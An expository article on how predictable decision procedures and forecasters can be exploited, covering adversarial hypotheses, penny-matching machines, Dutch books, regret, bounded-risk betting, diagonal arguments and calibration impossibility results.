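# How predictable decision procedures are exploited by adversarial hypotheses, and how coverage criteria prevent it

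## Repeated choices, bets and the hypotheses behind them

A decision procedure is a rule that fixes the next choice or forecast from what has happened so far. Examples include a chess program, a bookmaker's formula for setting odds, and the habit of carrying an umbrella on the day after rain. If the rule uses no randomness, anyone who knows it and can carry it out can work out the next choice in advance. That knowledge is often useful, because an opponent can prepare the winning reply and a bettor can wait for odds that the formula is about to get wrong. Decision theory and learning theory study how much a predictable procedure can lose this way and what protects it.

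A learning procedure can also be exploited by rules it consults. Many procedures use rival rules, called hypotheses, and rely more on those that have done well. An adversarial hypothesis computes the procedure's next step and takes advantage of it, for instance by predicting high payoffs only in rounds when the procedure won't test those predictions. A coverage criterion is a condition on how a procedure must treat its hypotheses, meant to prevent this kind of exploitation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes one. Roughly, the procedure must keep testing any hypothesis that continues to predict a higher payoff than the procedure's own estimate, and may keep rejecting it only if the tests turn out badly.

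### Rounds, options and rewards

In the framework behind that proposal, time runs in rounds, numbered *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each round the agent (another word for the decision procedure) sees a finite set of options, chooses one and estimates the reward it will bring. It then receives a reward *r*<sub>t</sub>. Both the estimate and the reward are between 0 and 1. The options can change from round to round and may depend on the agent's earlier choices. The environment is whatever sets the rewards, such as a slot machine, the weather or another player.

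The agent tries to maximize its reward in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later rounds. The framework includes only the reward for the option taken. The literature on bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) also assigns rewards to the untaken options and uses them to evaluate agents. But when the environment predicts the agent, those rewards are open to dispute, because a different choice might have come with a different prediction.

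Forecasting is a special case of this scheme. To forecast a bit, let the options be 0 and 1, and let the reward be 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. For a probability forecast, the options can be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the reward for announcing *p* when the bit is *y* can be 1 − (*p* − *y*)². A forecast of 0.7 then earns 0.91 if the bit is 1 and 0.51 if it is 0. Over many rounds, the forecaster whose forecasts are closest to the true chance tends to earn the most.

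A bet can be rescaled into a choice between a certain reward and an option that pays 1 or 0. If the bet gains *w* when it wins and costs *l* when it loses, adding *l* to every outcome and dividing by *l* + *w* makes winning worth 1, losing worth 0, and declining worth *l*/(*l* + *w*) for certain. A gambler who risks 3 to gain 2 is therefore choosing between that option and a sure 0.6, and should accept the bet only if the chance of winning exceeds 0.6. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent likewise chooses between 0.6 and the value of the 10<sup>100</sup>-th binary digit of π.

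### The pool of hypotheses

A hypothesis has the same form as an agent. In each round it recommends one of the options and promises a reward for taking it. For example, in a sequence of bets on π, round *t* might offer either the 2<sup>t</sup>-th binary digit or a sure amount *x*<sub>t</sub>. One hypothesis might always recommend the sure amount and promise *x*<sub>t</sub>. Its promises are always kept, but its recommendation is poor whenever *x*<sub>t</sub> is small. Another might always recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 1/2. Neither rule is a good policy alone, but an agent that uses both can pick the digit when the sure amount is below 1/2 and the sure amount when it is above.

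An agent's pool is the set of hypotheses it is willing to consider. Writers on bandit problems call these hypotheses experts, and writers on forecasting with betting markets call them traders, because their rules buy and sell at the forecaster's prices. The pool can be almost anything. Oesterheld and colleagues mention all computable hypotheses, all three-layer neural networks and all computer programs of eight megabytes. Satat's *Mind Reader*, a student project on guessing which of two keys a person will press next, has a much smaller pool of 26 experts. Some look for a bias towards one key over the last 5, 10, 15 or 20 presses, some for repeating patterns, and some for how the person reacts to winning and losing. The program weights the experts by their past errors and draws its guess at random with the resulting bias.

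An agent is judged against a pool of rules because no agent can meet an absolute standard of choosing well. For any finite run of rounds, some list of choices does at least as well as every other, and someone could write that list down by luck, but no agent can match every possible list. Oesterheld and colleagues also argue that no theory could specify how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. A more attainable standard is that the agent learns, over many rounds, to do about as well as the rules in a stated pool would justify. The pool is something like the prior in Bayesian statistics, which also fixes in advance what the learner can come to believe, and a poor pool sets an undemanding standard.

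### What a program can work out, and how fast

Most of the pools in this literature consist of programs, which can perform only computable tasks. A task is computable if some program finishes it correctly in a finite number of steps. In his 1953 survey *Computers and Automata*, the information theorist Claude Shannon explained the idea using Alan Turing's imaginary machine, which has a finite number of internal states and reads and writes single cells on an endless paper tape, moving one cell at a time. Every ordinary digital computer without a random element is equivalent to some machine of this kind. Turing showed that there are tasks none of these machines can do. For example, no machine can always tell, from the description of any other machine, whether that other machine will go on printing its answer forever or get stuck.

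Turing also showed that one universal machine can imitate all the others. Given the coded description of another machine, it computes the same thing, though usually much more slowly. Exploiting predictable agents depends on this fact, because a deterministic agent is a program, and anyone with the program's text and a fast enough computer can run it.

A hypothesis is sufficiently fast if it is what Oesterheld and colleagues call efficiently computable, meaning that its running time in round *t* stays within a constant multiple of some fixed budget *g*(*t*). If the budget is *t*², a hypothesis may use 2,500 steps in round 50, or a fixed multiple of that. The bet on π in round 50 concerns a digit more than a quadrillion places out. That digit is computable and not random, but nobody knows a way to guess the *n*-th digit better than by chance in substantially fewer than *n* steps. Bayesian decision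 theory in its usual form assumes an agent that knows every mathematical truth, so it requires calculating the digit before choosing, which is not practical for a real reasoner. A real reasoner should instead treat the digit as a coin toss and take the sure 0.6. An agent need not know this at the start, but it should learn it over a long series of such bets.

Limits on computing also affect whether a hypothesis can predict an agent. Rerunning an agent step by step takes at least as long as the agent took. An agent that runs every hypothesis it consults is slower than each of them, so none of them can fully rerun the agent in the time available. A hypothesis may still predict the one part that matters without a full rerun, for example if the agent runs its tests on a fixed schedule.

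### Opponents and hypotheses

An opponent and a hypothesis can both exploit a predictable agent, but they do so in different ways. The opponent acts on the rewards, by computing what the agent will choose and arranging for that choice to earn a low reward. In a zero-sum game, the opponent gains what the agent loses. The damage would be the same even if the agent had no pool of hypotheses.

A hypothesis cannot change the rewards. It can only recommend choices and promise rewards, and it gains influence when the agent follows it or gives it credit in a record of past performance. A hypothesis is a piece of code, and "adversarial" describes what the code does, not an intent behind it. Nobody has to plant a harmful hypothesis, because a pool that contains all programs of a certain speed includes harmful ones. Such a hypothesis can mislead an agent even when the environment does not react to the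 agent, as with the digits of π.

### Penny matching

An old children's game shows the opponent's role most clearly. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. One player wins if the faces match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the agent wins when the faces differ, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the opponent has a copy of the agent's program.

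The agent's program takes the record of past rounds and returns a face. Before each round, the opponent feeds the same record to the copy and lays down the face it returns. The coins match and the agent receives 0. Both sides then have the updated record, so the same thing happens in every later round. If a program keeps its face after a win, switches after a loss and opens with heads, it plays heads, tails, heads, tails, and loses each time. A more sophisticated program might detect after fifty straight losses that it is up against a predictor and reverse its usual pick, but the copy would reverse its pick too.

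So the result holds for every deterministic program that always produces a choice, provided the opponent knows the record and can finish the computation in time. Running the opponent's program doesn't help the agent, because that program begins by running the agent's, which begins by running the opponent's, and neither ever finishes. If the agent's program stops after a set time and falls back on a default, an opponent with more time can compute the default. But an agent that chooses by a fair coin toss the opponent cannot foresee wins half the rounds on average.

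Assuming that an opponent has a copy of one's program is extreme. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Oesterheld said that this is easier to imagine for AI systems, which might read one another's source code, than for people. He added that human organisations are partly transparent too, because outsiders can consult their rules and constitutions. An opponent can do quite well with much less than a full copy, as two engineers at Bell Laboratories found in the early 1950s.

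### The machines of Hagelbarger and Shannon

David Hagelbarger built a relay machine that played penny matching against his colleagues. His 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, gives a practical motive, which is that a telephone company might want a computer that adjusts itself because it serves large numbers of people whose needs keep changing. Shannon then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. Both machines won by matching the other player's coin, so they had to guess it. In a memo that LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* reproduces in part, Shannon remarked that his machine was "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins a guessing game by reading his opponents, whereas under John von Neumann's theory of games a player should play at random.

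*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the two machines worked. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost the round before last, had then kept or changed face, and had won or lost the last round. For each situation, it stored whether the player had kept or changed face on the last two occasions. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine bet that they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. Hagelbarger's machine used eight similar situations, based on its own results and choices, and kept a running count in each of whether repeating or changing its face would have won. It always followed the count if it had won the last two times in that situation, followed it with odds of three to one if it had won one of them, and ignored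 it if it had lost both.

Hagelbarger reported that the machines played several thousand games, connected through an umpire device, and that Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software, and Shannon's won by an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 plays. After 50 plays, Hagelbarger's machine was still ahead in three of the ten games, because neither machine had stored much yet. The group's own newer predictor, which searches the whole history for the longest repeated pattern, beat Shannon's machine by 57.3 to 42.7.

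Scores against people are harder to find. Breazu and colleagues write that their predictor usually beat the few people they tried it on, but they left out the figures, which they considered statistically worthless. According to a South China Morning Post review of a book by the science writer William Poundstone, Shannon's machine beat everyone who played it, using 16 bits of memory. Poundstone's account in Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) includes one exception, Shannon himself. These reports are anecdotal. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) provides firmer evidence, reporting that a modern program won against 27 of 30 volunteers. The advantage depends on people failing to be random. Against a simulated player that pressed keys at random, Satat's program was wrong half the time.

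Shannon's exception arises because his machine was also a decision procedure, and a deterministic one whenever it had found a pattern. Suppose a player can remember all 16 bits (two for each of the eight situations). After the player does the same thing twice in a given situation, the machine predicts a third repeat, so the player does the opposite and is certain to win. That breaks the pattern, so the machine guesses at random on the next visit to the same situation. The player repeats the new move and has an even chance of winning. The machine then predicts that move again, and the player reverses. Certain wins alternate with even chances, so the player wins three rounds out of four in the long run.

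## What it means for a procedure to be exploited

Most people would say that a player who beats Shannon's machine by tracking its memory is exploiting the machine. The literature has no single definition of exploitation. Philosophers of probability usually mean that someone could sell the agent a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Writers on repeated games measure regret, the gap between the agent's earnings and those of the best rule in a pool. Writers who treat forecasts as prices ask whether a bettor could grow rich at those prices while risking only a fixed sum. These definitions conflict even in simple cases, such as a forecaster who keeps announcing the wrong chance for a biased coin.

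### Sure loss

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. An agent's betting quotient for the statement is the price, as a fraction of the payout, at which the agent would either buy or sell the ticket. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own quotients, that together lose the agent money in every possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability". Bruno de Finetti later called quotients that allow a Dutch book "incoherent".

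Two bets are enough to guarantee that an agent loses money. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has a betting quotient of 0.51 for a statement and 0.51 for its negation, so it pays 51 cents for a ticket on each. The two tickets cost $1.02 and exactly one of them pays $1, so the agent loses 2 cents whether or not the statement is true. If the quotients added up to 0.98 instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent and make the same profit.

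The example illustrates a general theorem. Whenever an agent's quotients break an axiom of probability, some set of bets at those quotients loses for certain. The axioms require that no quotient is negative, that a logical truth has a quotient of 1, and that the quotient for "one or the other" of two incompatible statements is the sum of their separate quotients. Suppose an agent's quotients for a football match are 0.4 for a home win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.6 for "home win or draw". A bookmaker sells the agent tickets on the first two for a total of 70 cents and buys a ticket on the third for 60. Whatever the result, the payouts cancel and the agent loses 10 cents. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, that if the quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients loses for certain.

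The bets need not all take place at once. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a series of three that depends on how an agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent gives some piece of news a chance of 0.2 and would now bet on a statement at 0.5 on condition that the news arrives. But if the news does arrive, the agent's rule will raise the quotient to 0.6. A bookmaker who knows the rule makes two bets today:

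- The agent pays 2 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if the news arrives.
- The agent sells, for 50 cents, a $1 ticket on the statement, and both sides cancel the sale if the news does not arrive.

If there is no news, the agent has lost 2 cents. If there is news, the bookmaker sells the agent a $1 ticket on the statement for 60 cents. The two tickets on the statement then cancel, and the agent has received 8 cents and 50 cents but paid 60, so it is again down 2 cents. The agent's betting quotients can be coherent on each day taken separately, but the bookmaker still profits by knowing today what the agent's procedure will do tomorrow.

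An agent open to a "sure" loss in this sense may never suffer it, because the agent may never meet a clever bookmaker or may refuse to bet. The same quotients would also give the agent a sure gain if the bookmaker took the wrong side of each bet, an arrangement the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". Some defenders of the argument therefore imagine forced betting, where the agent must post quotients and an opponent chooses the stakes and the side. Penny matching is similar because the agent has to lay down a coin in every round.

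Avoiding certain loss is too strict a standard for an agent with limited computing power that bets on mathematical statements. The remote digit of π in the earlier example is either necessarily 0 or necessarily 1, so an agent with a betting quotient of 1/2 will certainly lose to anyone who has computed the digit and bets accordingly. A quotient of 0 or 1 might happen to be right and avoid the loss, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an intermediate quotient can reflect the agent's evidence better.

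Coherence is too lenient a standard for forecasts of a biased coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a forecaster announces 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails before every toss. These betting quotients add up to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against the forecaster, who can repeat the mistake for a million tosses and remain coherent.

### Regret

Regret takes account of such mistakes because it uses the results. Let *c*<sub>t</sub> be the agent's choice in round *t*, let *h*<sub>t</sub> be the recommendation of hypothesis *h*, and let *r*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) be the reward that option *a* would bring in that round. After *T* rounds, the agent's regret against a pool *H* is

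Regret(*T*) = max<sub>*h* in *H*</sub> Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> [*r*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>t</sub>) − *r*<sub>t</sub>(*c*<sub>t</sub>)].

The sum is the extra reward the agent would have received by following *h* throughout, and the maximum picks out the best hypothesis in hindsight. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld used the example of a chess novice who takes advice from ten people, one of whom is a grandmaster. A novice who learns sensibly should end up doing at least as well as the grandmaster's advice would allow, since the novice could always follow it.

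An agent has vanishing regret if Regret(*T*)/*T* falls to zero or below in the long run. Total regret may still grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds. With an infinite pool, the usual requirement is that average regret vanishes against each hypothesis separately. The property is also called Hannan consistency, after the statistician James Hannan, who published bounds on regret in repeated games in 1957. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) records that he was an army weather forecaster during the Second World War, in a unit that at one stage searched old records for days like the present one and forecast whatever had usually followed. His later strategies also rely on the past, since they play a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's moves so far. Few people read the 1957 paper, partly because of its cryptic style, and machine learning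 researchers rediscovered its significance in the 1990s.

The coin forecaster does have regret. With the reward 1 − (*p* − *y*)², a forecast of 1/2 earns 0.75 on every toss. A constant forecast of 0.6 earns 0.84 on heads and 0.64 on tails, which averages 0.76 when 60% of tosses are heads. Regret against that hypothesis grows by about 0.01 a round and reaches about 10 after a thousand tosses, so the average regret per round does not vanish.

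Learning from experience is not enough to make regret vanish. In a thesis on repeated penny matching, Li examined the strategy of playing the best reply to the opponent's past moves and reported that it does not work against every sequence. For example, an agent that wins when the faces differ would play whichever face the opponent has played less often, and heads in a tie. An opponent who alternates, beginning with heads, then matches the agent and wins every round, although the agent could have won half the rounds by always playing the same face.

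All these calculations assume that *r*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) exists for options the agent did not take. This is harmless for the coin, because the toss would have come out the same under any forecast. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) calls such an environment an oblivious adversary, with weather prediction as an example, and contrasts it with an adaptive adversary, which reacts to the player's actions as competitors do in the stock market. When the environment reacts, the formula changes the agent's choices but keeps the environment's reactions to the choices the agent actually made. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe this as the player somehow playing a different sequence in secret, and they doubt that it is an interesting standard of comparison.

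Their proof includes a case in which the formula leaves out a large loss. Restated in rewards, the environment gives 1 in the first round, whatever the agent does. If the agent's first choice was heads, every later round gives 0, and otherwise every later round gives 1. An agent that opens with heads receives 1 in total. Its regret is zero because, after that opening, no choice in any later round would have given it more. But an agent that played tails from the start would have received *T*. An agent can even lower its regret by finding an action that makes every option bad in the next round and playing it repeatedly, since the alternatives then look as bad as its own choice.

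Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which compares what the agent earned with what the best fixed sequence would have earned if the agent had played it from the beginning. In the example just given, policy regret is *T* − 1. No learning procedure can keep policy regret small against every adaptive environment, because for each procedure there is an environment that punishes its likely opening. If the environment reacts only to the last *m* actions, a learner can do better by repeating each action in blocks much longer than *m*, so that most of each block shows how the environment responds to steady use of that action. Policy regret repairs the comparison but adds an assumption, because calculating it requires knowing how the environment would have responded to a history that never happened.

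### Unbounded profit at bounded risk

Betting gives another way to use the results, without asking what an untaken option would have paid. Before each toss, the forecaster announces a price *p*<sub>t</sub> for a ticket that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. A bettor buys *s*<sub>t</sub> tickets, or sells them if *s*<sub>t</sub> is negative. If *y*<sub>t</sub> is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the bettor's capital *K* changes according to

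*K*<sub>t</sub> = *K*<sub>t−1</sub> + *s*<sub>t</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>t</sub>).

The bettor exploits the forecaster if the bettor's capital never falls below a fixed floor, usually zero, but grows without bound. Jean Ville used this kind of betting in the 1930s to study what it means for a sequence to be random, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk later based a general theory of probability on it.

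Without the floor, even correct prices would count as exploitable. Suppose a bet on heads with a fair coin is priced at 1/2, which is correct. A gambler with unlimited credit can stake 1 on heads and double the stake after every loss. The first head brings a net gain of 1, and the gambler can then start again, so the winnings grow without limit. But after ten tails in a row, the gambler is 1,023 in debt and has to stake 1,024 on the next toss.

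A bettor facing the forecaster who announces 1/2 for the 60 per cent coin can keep their capital above zero by staking a fixed fraction of it on each toss. Suppose the bettor starts with 1 and always stakes a fifth of current capital on heads. Heads multiplies the capital by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. Ten tosses with six heads turn 1 into 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22. With the same proportion of heads, the capital is about 7.5 after 100 tosses and more than 500 million after 1,000. The average logarithmic growth per toss is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02. Since this is positive, the capital grows without limit with probability 1.

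A bettor who is right about the coin can still lose by staking too much. Staking half the capital each time leads to ruin in the long run, because six heads and four tails turn 1 into about 0.71. But the forecaster counts as exploitable if any bettor in the pool succeeds. If the coin were fair, no choice of stakes would help. The bettor's average capital would stay at 1, and Ville showed that the chance of its ever reaching 100 would be at most 1 in 100. A large fortune after finitely many rounds is therefore evidence against the forecaster, although no finite record can establish that the capital is unbounded.

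*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a version of this definition for an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and presents it as a weaker form of the ban on Dutch books. The agent may be open to a Dutch book on some days. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at 51 cents each on one occasion makes only 2 cents, which does not count as exploitation. It becomes exploitation if the bookmaker can do this every day, because the profit is then unlimited and free of risk.

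Whether a forecaster counts as exploitable depends on which traders may bet against it. A trader who has already computed the digits of π can keep winning money from any forecaster that keeps assigning probability 1/2 to claims about them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only traders whose running time is polynomial in the number of days, so that a forecaster does not count as exploitable merely because a slower calculation would have revealed the answer.

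### The definitions applied to penny matching

A deterministic agent loses every round of penny matching against an opponent who has a copy of its program, because the opponent can run the copy to predict each move. This is not a Dutch book in the strict sense, which requires a loss in every possible outcome. If the agent lays down heads, the opponent could lay down tails, and the agent would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a looser reading, on which a loss is sure if there is a mechanical recipe for inflicting it. The loss is sure in this sense, since running the copy is such a recipe, but an agent that could decline the game would avoid it.

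The agent's regret over *T* rounds is at least *T*/2. The agent earns nothing, while the hypothesis "always play heads" would have won every round in which the opponent played tails, and "always play tails" would have won the rest. At least one of these hypotheses would therefore have won half the rounds or more. Both players see the coins, so they can calculate the exact regret afterwards.

But that calculation holds the opponent's coins fixed. The earlier program opens with heads and switches only after a loss. If the agent had always played heads instead, the result would have depended on which program the opponent used to predict it. Against an opponent that still used a copy of the old program, heads would have lost the first round, won the second, lost the third and so on, winning about *T*/2 rounds in total. If the opponent had obtained a copy of the new program, heads would have lost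 every round. The agent's policy regret is therefore about *T*/2 against the first opponent and zero against the second, although both play the same coins against the earlier program.

Defining exploitation as profit at bounded risk avoids this dispute and counts only bets that the two sides could actually settle. Each round amounts to an even-odds bet that the faces will differ. The opponent bets that they will match, stakes all available capital and doubles it each round, reaching 1,024 times the original sum after ten rounds. A player who knows the memory of Shannon's machine can do nearly as well by staking everything when the machine has found a pattern and nothing when it guesses at random.

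The table sets these cases beside an agent that tosses a fair coin against an opponent who lays down heads every time.

| Case | Sure loss | Regret per round | Unbounded profit at bounded risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotients of 0.51 on both sides, every day | Yes | 2 cents, compared with not trading | Yes |
| Forecast of 1/2 for a 60 per cent coin | No | About 0.01 | Yes |
| Deterministic program against an opponent with a copy | Only on the looser reading | At least 1/2 | Yes |
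| Fair coin toss against an opponent who always lays heads | No | About 1/2 | No |

In the last case, the agent wins half the rounds, although always playing tails would have won them all. The agent misses an opportunity, but nobody can reliably profit from its play. Regret does not distinguish missed opportunities from losses to an opponent. Game theorists use "exploitability" to mean how much a best responder would gain against a fixed strategy, beyond the value of the game. By that measure, a fair coin toss in matching pennies has an exploitability of zero.

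The definitions also require different information. Anyone who knows an agent's betting quotients can look for a Dutch book before the first round. Calculating a bettor's capital requires the agent's prices and the outcomes that settle the bets. Calculating regret requires the rewards of the options the agent didn't take, which the framework of Oesterheld and colleagues leaves out.

Suppose an agent in that framework has a familiar option that always gives a reward of 0.5. It takes that option in every round and expects 0.5. Its expectations are coherent and match what it receives. A hypothesis in its pool recommends another option and promises 0.9. The promise may be right or wrong, but the agent never tries that option, so its reward stays unknown. Nobody can calculate the agent's regret, and a bet on the unknown reward would never settle. What must a rational agent do about an untested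 hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects?

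## Sequences built to defeat a deterministic forecaster

When forecasting a sequence of bits, the forecaster has no untested options, because it sees every outcome whatever it predicted and can check each hypothesis in its pool against it. Even so, every deterministic forecaster does badly on some sequences. The proofs use a diagonal argument, which runs a procedure and then does whatever defeats its output. The opponent in penny matching does this during play, but in forecasting someone could write down the whole sequence before the first round.

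### Putnam's sequence

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a diagonal argument about forecasting in 1963, in an essay on "degree of confirmation" and inductive logic. His target was Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for the degree to which observations confirm a prediction. Putnam reasoned that if a correct formula of this kind existed, a computer that followed it would be the cleverest possible learning machine. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out two conditions such a machine would have to meet, here slightly simplified:

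- The machine learns every computable pattern. If the outcomes follow one, the probability it gives to the actual next outcome eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there.
- The machine is itself computable.

No forecaster meets both conditions. For any computable forecaster, the following steps generate a sequence that it never learns:

1. Compute the probability that the forecaster gives to a 1 in the first round.
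2. If this probability is above 1/2, make the outcome 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. Add the outcome to the record and compute the forecaster's probability for a 1 in the next round.
4. Choose the next outcome by the rule in step 2, and go on in this way forever.

The forecaster never assigns the actual outcome a probability above 1/2. The sequence is computable because the four steps form a program that contains the forecaster.

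Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* ones in *n* rounds. The first forecast is 1/2, so the outcome is 1. The next is 2/3, so the outcome is 0. The forecasts continue 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, and the outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0. Laplace's rule never detects the alternation because it only counts ones. A better forecaster could check for alternation, but the four steps would then generate a different sequence for it. Some other program can predict each of these sequences, such as the one that generated it, but Putnam argued that no single computable forecaster can learn them all.

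Carnap replied that the difficulty did not affect his published methods, because they did not assume that observations came in any order. He also thought Putnam was asking for too much. He answered that no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's example that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red. He would require a method to learn only "laws of finite span", in which the chance of an outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. Putnam held that scientists' existing methods could establish the law about primes, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to establish it too.

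Carnap's restriction weakens the conclusion, although Laplace's rule still fails by his standard because alternation is a law of finite span. If a computable forecaster learns every strict pattern of finite span, the four steps must produce a sequence that follows none of them. Whether that counts as a failure depends on which patterns the forecaster was supposed to learn.

### Cover's average

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover studied predictors that name the next bit instead of giving it a probability. His starting point was that, averaged over all sequences of a given length, every predictor is wrong half the time. For a deterministic predictor and sequences of length three, the proof only requires counting errors over the eight possible sequences:

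1. In round 1, the predictor has seen nothing, so it names the same bit for all eight sequences. Four of them begin with the other bit, which makes four errors.
2. In round 2, the predictor knows the first bit. It names one bit for the four sequences that begin with 0 and one, perhaps different, for the four that begin with 1. In each group, two sequences continue with the other bit, which makes four more errors.
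3. In round 3, the eight sequences form four pairs that share their first two bits. The predictor names one bit for each pair, and the two members of the pair end differently. That makes one error per pair, or four in all.

A predictor that begins with 0 and then repeats the last outcome makes 12 errors in 24 predictions, as the table shows.

| Sequence | Predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 0 |
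| 001 | 000 | 1 |
| 010 | 001 | 2 |
| 011 | 001 | 1 |
| 100 | 010 | 2 |
| 101 | 010 | 3 |
| 110 | 011 | 2 |
| 111 | 011 | 1 |

The predictor is wrong every time on exactly one sequence, 101, which is the one a diagonal argument constructs. Rakhlin points out in *Online Methods in Machine Learning* that every deterministic predictor has such a sequence. There is only one of each length, because each bit must be the opposite of the predictor's answer, and the earlier bits determine that answer. Less extreme failures are more common. Any deterministic predictor makes 60 or more errors on about 3 per cent of 100-bit sequences.

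A predictor can do better than chance on some sequences only by doing worse on others. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016) conclude in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* that we cannot rank predictors if we treat all sequences equally.

Cover also proved a converse for predictors that may randomize. Suppose we choose an acceptable share of errors for every sequence of length *n*. If these shares average 1/2, and changing one bit never changes the share by more than 1/*n*, then some randomized predictor has exactly those expected shares of errors. Rakhlin and Sridharan use this to show that a randomized predictor can err about 30 per cent of the time on any long sequence with 30 per cent ones, without knowing the proportion beforehand. A deterministic predictor can't give this guarantee for every proportion at once, because the guarantee never allows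 much more than half the predictions to be wrong, and every deterministic predictor is wrong at every step of some sequence.

### Calibration

Counting errors is a poor way to judge probability forecasts, because a dry day does not make a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain wrong. A common alternative is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses.

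Let π<sub>t</sub> be the forecast for day *t*, and let *y*<sub>t</sub> be 1 if it rains that day and 0 if not. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, calls *y*<sub>t</sub> − π<sub>t</sub> the forecaster's discrepancy on that day. Calibration requires the average discrepancy to approach zero over any infinite group of days that a chosen rule picks out, such as the days with a forecast of 0.7 or those with a forecast of at least 0.5. The rule may use past outcomes and the day's forecast, but not the day's outcome.

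Whether a forecaster is calibrated depends on how the days are grouped. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces 1/2 is calibrated by the first definition, because it rains on half the days. But the forecaster fails a test restricted to even-numbered days, when it either always rains or never does.

The statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must expect to be calibrated. Such a forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible sequences, and makes each forecast by conditioning it on the outcomes so far. Dawid considered the consequences of this result "destructive" for the theory of coherence. If it has rained on only half of the days that the forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, the forecaster can't adjust future forecasts to correct for this without becoming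 incoherent. A prior that was calibrated on every possible sequence would avoid the conflict, but Dawid doubted that one exists, though he didn't rule it out.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, answered the question in one page. His construction produces random weather whose chance of rain depends on the forecast:

1. Take the forecaster's probability *x* for rain.
2. If *x* is at most 1/2, set the true chance of rain to *x* + 1/2. If *x* is above 1/2, set it to 1 − *x*.
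3. Draw the weather with that chance, add it to the record and repeat.

On days with a forecast of 0.3 it rains 80 per cent of the time, and on days with a forecast of 0.7 it rains 30 per cent of the time. The true chance never equals the forecast, so any value that the forecaster uses infinitely often is wrong in the long run. But the error can be small, as when a forecast of 0.51 produces a true chance of 0.49.

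Dawid gave a simpler construction in a comment on Oakes's paper, in which the error is always large:

1. Compute the forecast.
2. If it is below 1/2, make the outcome 1. Otherwise make it 0.
3. Add the outcome to the record and repeat.

It always rains on days with a forecast below 1/2, so the discrepancy, 1 − π<sub>t</sub>, is more than 1/2. It never rains on the other days, so the discrepancy, −π<sub>t</sub>, is −1/2 or lower. At least one of these two groups contains infinitely many days, and its average discrepancy can't approach zero. For example, suppose a forecaster announces 0.7 on 60 days and 0.2 on 40. The forecasts are off by 0.7 in the first group and 0.8 in the second, so the average calibration error is 0.74. The lowest possible error is 1/2, which occurs if the forecaster announces 1/2 every day and it never rains.

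An average over all days can hide these errors. If a forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.5, it rains after every forecast of 0.49 and never after 0.5. Half the days are rainy and the average forecast is 0.495, which looks nearly perfect, although each group of forecasts is off by about 0.5. The example also depends on the weather reversing when the forecast moves by one percentage point, as it does at 1/2 under both Dawid's and Oakes's rules. If the chance of rain varied continuously with the forecast, some forecast would equal the chance of rain that followed it, and the forecaster could announce that one.

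### What the constructions assume

All these constructions require a forecaster whose next output is determined by the record. As in penny matching, a predictor that guesses by tossing a fair coin is wrong in only half the rounds on average. But Belot notes that randomizing over probability forecasts makes no difference by itself if the adversary sees the announced probability before choosing the outcome, though forecasters who randomize can win some variants of the game.

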